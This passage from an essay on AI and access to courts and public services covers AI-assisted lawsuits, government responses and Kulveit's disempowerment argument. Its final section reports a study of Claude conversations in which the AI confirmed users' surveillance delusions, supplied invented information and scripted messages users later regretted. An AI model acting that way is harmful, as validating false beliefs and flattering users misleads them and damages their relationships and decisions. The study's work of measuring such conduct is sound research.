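Data from American courts give a better idea of who is using AI to sue. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT appeared and 16.9% afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year. Their share was almost flat until late 2022 and then rose by about three percentage points a year, which fits the gradual spread of a new tool better than a single event such as the pandemic.

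Cohen-Sasson identified complaints that AI had probably helped to write by looking for sentences of similar length, words that AI models use especially often and a varied vocabulary. These features cannot prove that a particular person used AI. But the share of freely written complaints with a high combined score rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared, and it rose as more people used the program.

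About 79% of the complaints that looked AI-written came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others, so they did not come only from a few frequent litigants. The complaints that looked AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others, and there was no sign that the people who filed them won more often. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may have made it easier to draft a complaint but not to obtain a remedy.

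The comparison cannot show that AI made anyone's complaint worse, because AI may have brought in people with weaker cases who previously would not have made the effort to write a complaint. More people could win even if the success rate stayed the same. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 4,152 cases in an average quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so if 2% had won in both periods, the number of winners would have risen from 83 to 128. Cohen-Sasson adds that some people value being heard even when they lose.

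AI seems to have helped poor people sue, but helped people with some money more. During the surge, the proportion of plaintiffs without lawyers who received a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42% to 36%. The number with a waiver probably still rose, from about 1,760 a quarter to about 2,310, because the total grew so much.

### What governments can do, and who loses

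Schmitz and colleagues found that the strain on services has been moderate so far, and they expect governments to be able to contain it. It is harder to say who will bear the burden, since a government can discourage requests or increase its capacity to handle them.

| Response | How soon it works | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Quickly | People with little cash, even if their case is good |
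| Limits on requests, or appointments in person | Quickly | Frequent users such as journalists; people who are disabled, far away or at work |
| Smaller benefits or narrower eligibility | After a change in the law | All claimants, including those who never used AI |
| More staff | After hiring and training | Taxpayers, or users of whatever service loses the money |
| Simpler forms and automatic payments | Often after years | People who need help before the new system is ready |
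| AI that processes requests | Fairly quickly for single steps | People with unusual cases, if the system handles them badly |

A fee is a poor test of merit, though it can seem fair because it makes people think before they apply. Suppose an appeal costs £30 and two people each have a one-in-four chance of winning £400. The appeal is worth £100 on average to each of them, but one has only £12 left until Friday and cannot pay. A third person with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning £10,000 has as much reason to pay. Waivers for people on low incomes would help, but applicants would have to fill in another form to get one.

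Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-written requests. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation on energy policy. Such measures help with large numbers of submissions but not with long ones, so a court that receives a 4,000-page letter needs a page limit instead.

New obstacles could leave people who don't use AI worse off than before. Suppose a form takes two hours by hand and ten minutes with an agent. Applications double, so the office starts requiring an interview. The interview takes every applicant an afternoon, and those without agents still spend two hours on the form. This is the main danger of quick responses, because people without AI are likely to include many of the oldest and poorest applicants.

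AI could also force governments to be more open about what they are willing to pay. The British government budgets for benefits based on how many people have claimed in the past, which is usually fewer than the number entitled to them. If AI agents helped everyone who is entitled to claim, the government would have to find more money or ask Parliament to cut the benefit. Claimants could lose money from a cut, but voters would see the decision and could punish the government for it.

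Governments had responded to the surge in just over half of the 84 cases, mostly in small ways. They introduced AI tools in 21, for example to sort public comments in Britain and to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. They added obstacles in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Using AI on both sides could become wasteful if a claimant's agent expands three facts into forty pages and the office's system reduces those pages to three facts, which may differ from the originals. A structured form with fields for the three facts would serve both sides better.

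The judges' association NRV proposes something similar, a digital route into the social courts that guides people through an application. Jobcentres could also make fewer mistakes. When an office's own errors account for half of the successful objections, better first decisions would reduce disputes without preventing anyone from bringing one.

### Companies and governments get AI too

Courts and benefit offices are often supposed to be neutral or even helpful. The prospects are different when an individual uses AI against an opponent that also has it. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that people could lose influence even if everyone had a loyal AI representative.

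He argues that it would be strange if companies and governments did not also get AI representatives, since the companies build the AI and can spend more on running it. If they do, their representatives will probably be more capable than the ones most people can afford.

Large companies already have better lawyers than individuals do, and Kulveit thinks AI widens the gap. Today a company relies on human brains, so a person who sues it faces other people, and a clever plaintiff can sometimes beat them. With AI, the plaintiff's cheap model might face a far more powerful one that the company can run for as long as it likes. Companies also lose a lot of information as it passes between employees. If AI systems replace the employees, that handicap may largely disappear, whereas individuals have less to gain because their brains already pursue their aims well.

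Even if individuals had AIs as capable as a company's, this might not restore the balance between them, because a company can make all of its AIs work for one goal. Individuals' AIs serve people who want different things, and have to agree before they can act together.

To make the problem concrete, Kulveit assigns 60% of the world's agency to people, 20% to corporations and 20% to states. By agency he means roughly the capacity to pursue goals effectively. Suppose AI doubles people's agency and multiplies that of the other two by five:

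| | Before | Multiplied by | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 2 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Corporations | 20 | 5 | 100 | 31.25% |
| States | 20 | 5 | 100 | 31.25% |

People's share of agency falls from 60% to 37.5% even though they can do twice as much as before, which is relative disempowerment. Kulveit offers the shares only as an illustration, the multipliers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure agency this way.

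For people's share of agency to rise, AI would have to multiply their agency by more than it multiplied that of corporations and states on average. If it doubled everyone's agency, the shares would stay the same. If it doubled people's agency and tripled that of corporations and states, people's share would fall to half.

AI could benefit individuals more than institutions. Someone who has never had a lawyer gains more from a competent one than a company gains from its hundredth. Individuals may also adopt AI faster, because they don't need to get a budget approved or consult a legal department first. More than 86% of the conversations that Iscenko and colleagues studied in Google's chatbot and AI search were not about work, though their data excluded much business use of AI. Individuals could therefore benefit more at first, with institutions catching up later.

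How much the share matters depends on whether anyone is working against the person. Two families who want to fly to Cape Town can both get there, and the widow's claim does not usually require anyone else to lose. In such cases, doubling a person's agency helps them even if corporations gain more. In a lawsuit over a fixed sum, or a contest to influence a law, being twice as effective is little use against an opponent who has become five times as effective. Even then, better AI does not guarantee victory, because a judge may find that the weaker side is right.

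AI could also help people act together. Many sub-postmasters have said that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having problems with Horizon. Agents that compared their users' complaints might have shown within weeks that this was false, though they could not have forced Fujitsu to hand over its error logs. One reader replied to Kulveit that individuals' AIs might reach agreement much more easily than human negotiators, at least when their users share some values. Another proposed that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI and have these representatives debate under fixed rules, like an enormous parliament. That reader thought an unregulated contest would favour whoever was already rich or willing to take risks.

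Kulveit thinks AI representatives are worth having, but he also wants a state committed to increasing its citizens' power. This may be right, but he argued earlier that states will have less reason to serve people they no longer need. Individual AI cannot substitute for such a state, though it might help people demand one while they still have bargaining power. He also admits that nobody has a good theory of how AIs of unequal ability bargain. His research group tried to study this with experiments but had to cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money.

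### When the helper does the judging

An AI can weaken its user's control even when no company or government opposes that user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between Claude and members of the public from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

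They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mainly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the person. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

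The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and under 1% on software.

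In some conversations, the AI told people who believed they were under surveillance that ordinary coincidences proved it. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages in full, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-drafted message they later regretted. Some said, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably underestimates, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

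The problem seems to have grown. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users mostly like these conversations. They usually asked for the verdict or the script, rarely argued with it, and gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to conversations in general. An adult who finds it hard to write a kind message to an ex-husband may reasonably want somebody else to write it, and people have long asked friends, priests and horoscopes whether to leave their partners. The study does not compare Claude's advice with the advice people get from these sources. Sharma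 and colleagues do not think deference is always harmful. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have a satellite map has lost a skill but can still get where they want to go.

The ratings are good evidence against the claim that AI forces its judgement on people, but poor evidence that the advice was good. Users who had sent messages they regretted gave below-average ratings, while those who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, and most of them still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. Unlike the woman with an accountant, who can dismiss him for bad work, a user whose AI has convinced him that his neighbours are spies has no reason to stop using it.

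Most people who use AI to deal with an institution face more ordinary risks. Mistaken advice can cost them money. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Klagen vor Arbeitsgerichten* (2026) reports that some people who sued in German labour courts faced unexpected costs because they relied on AI. Text written by AI may also misstate what they think. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a forest and, being short of time, asks an AI to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it. If the letter misstates her position, she has argued for something she does not want, even though her beliefs and values have not changed. Reading the draft before sending it would usually prevent this, if it is short enough to read in full.
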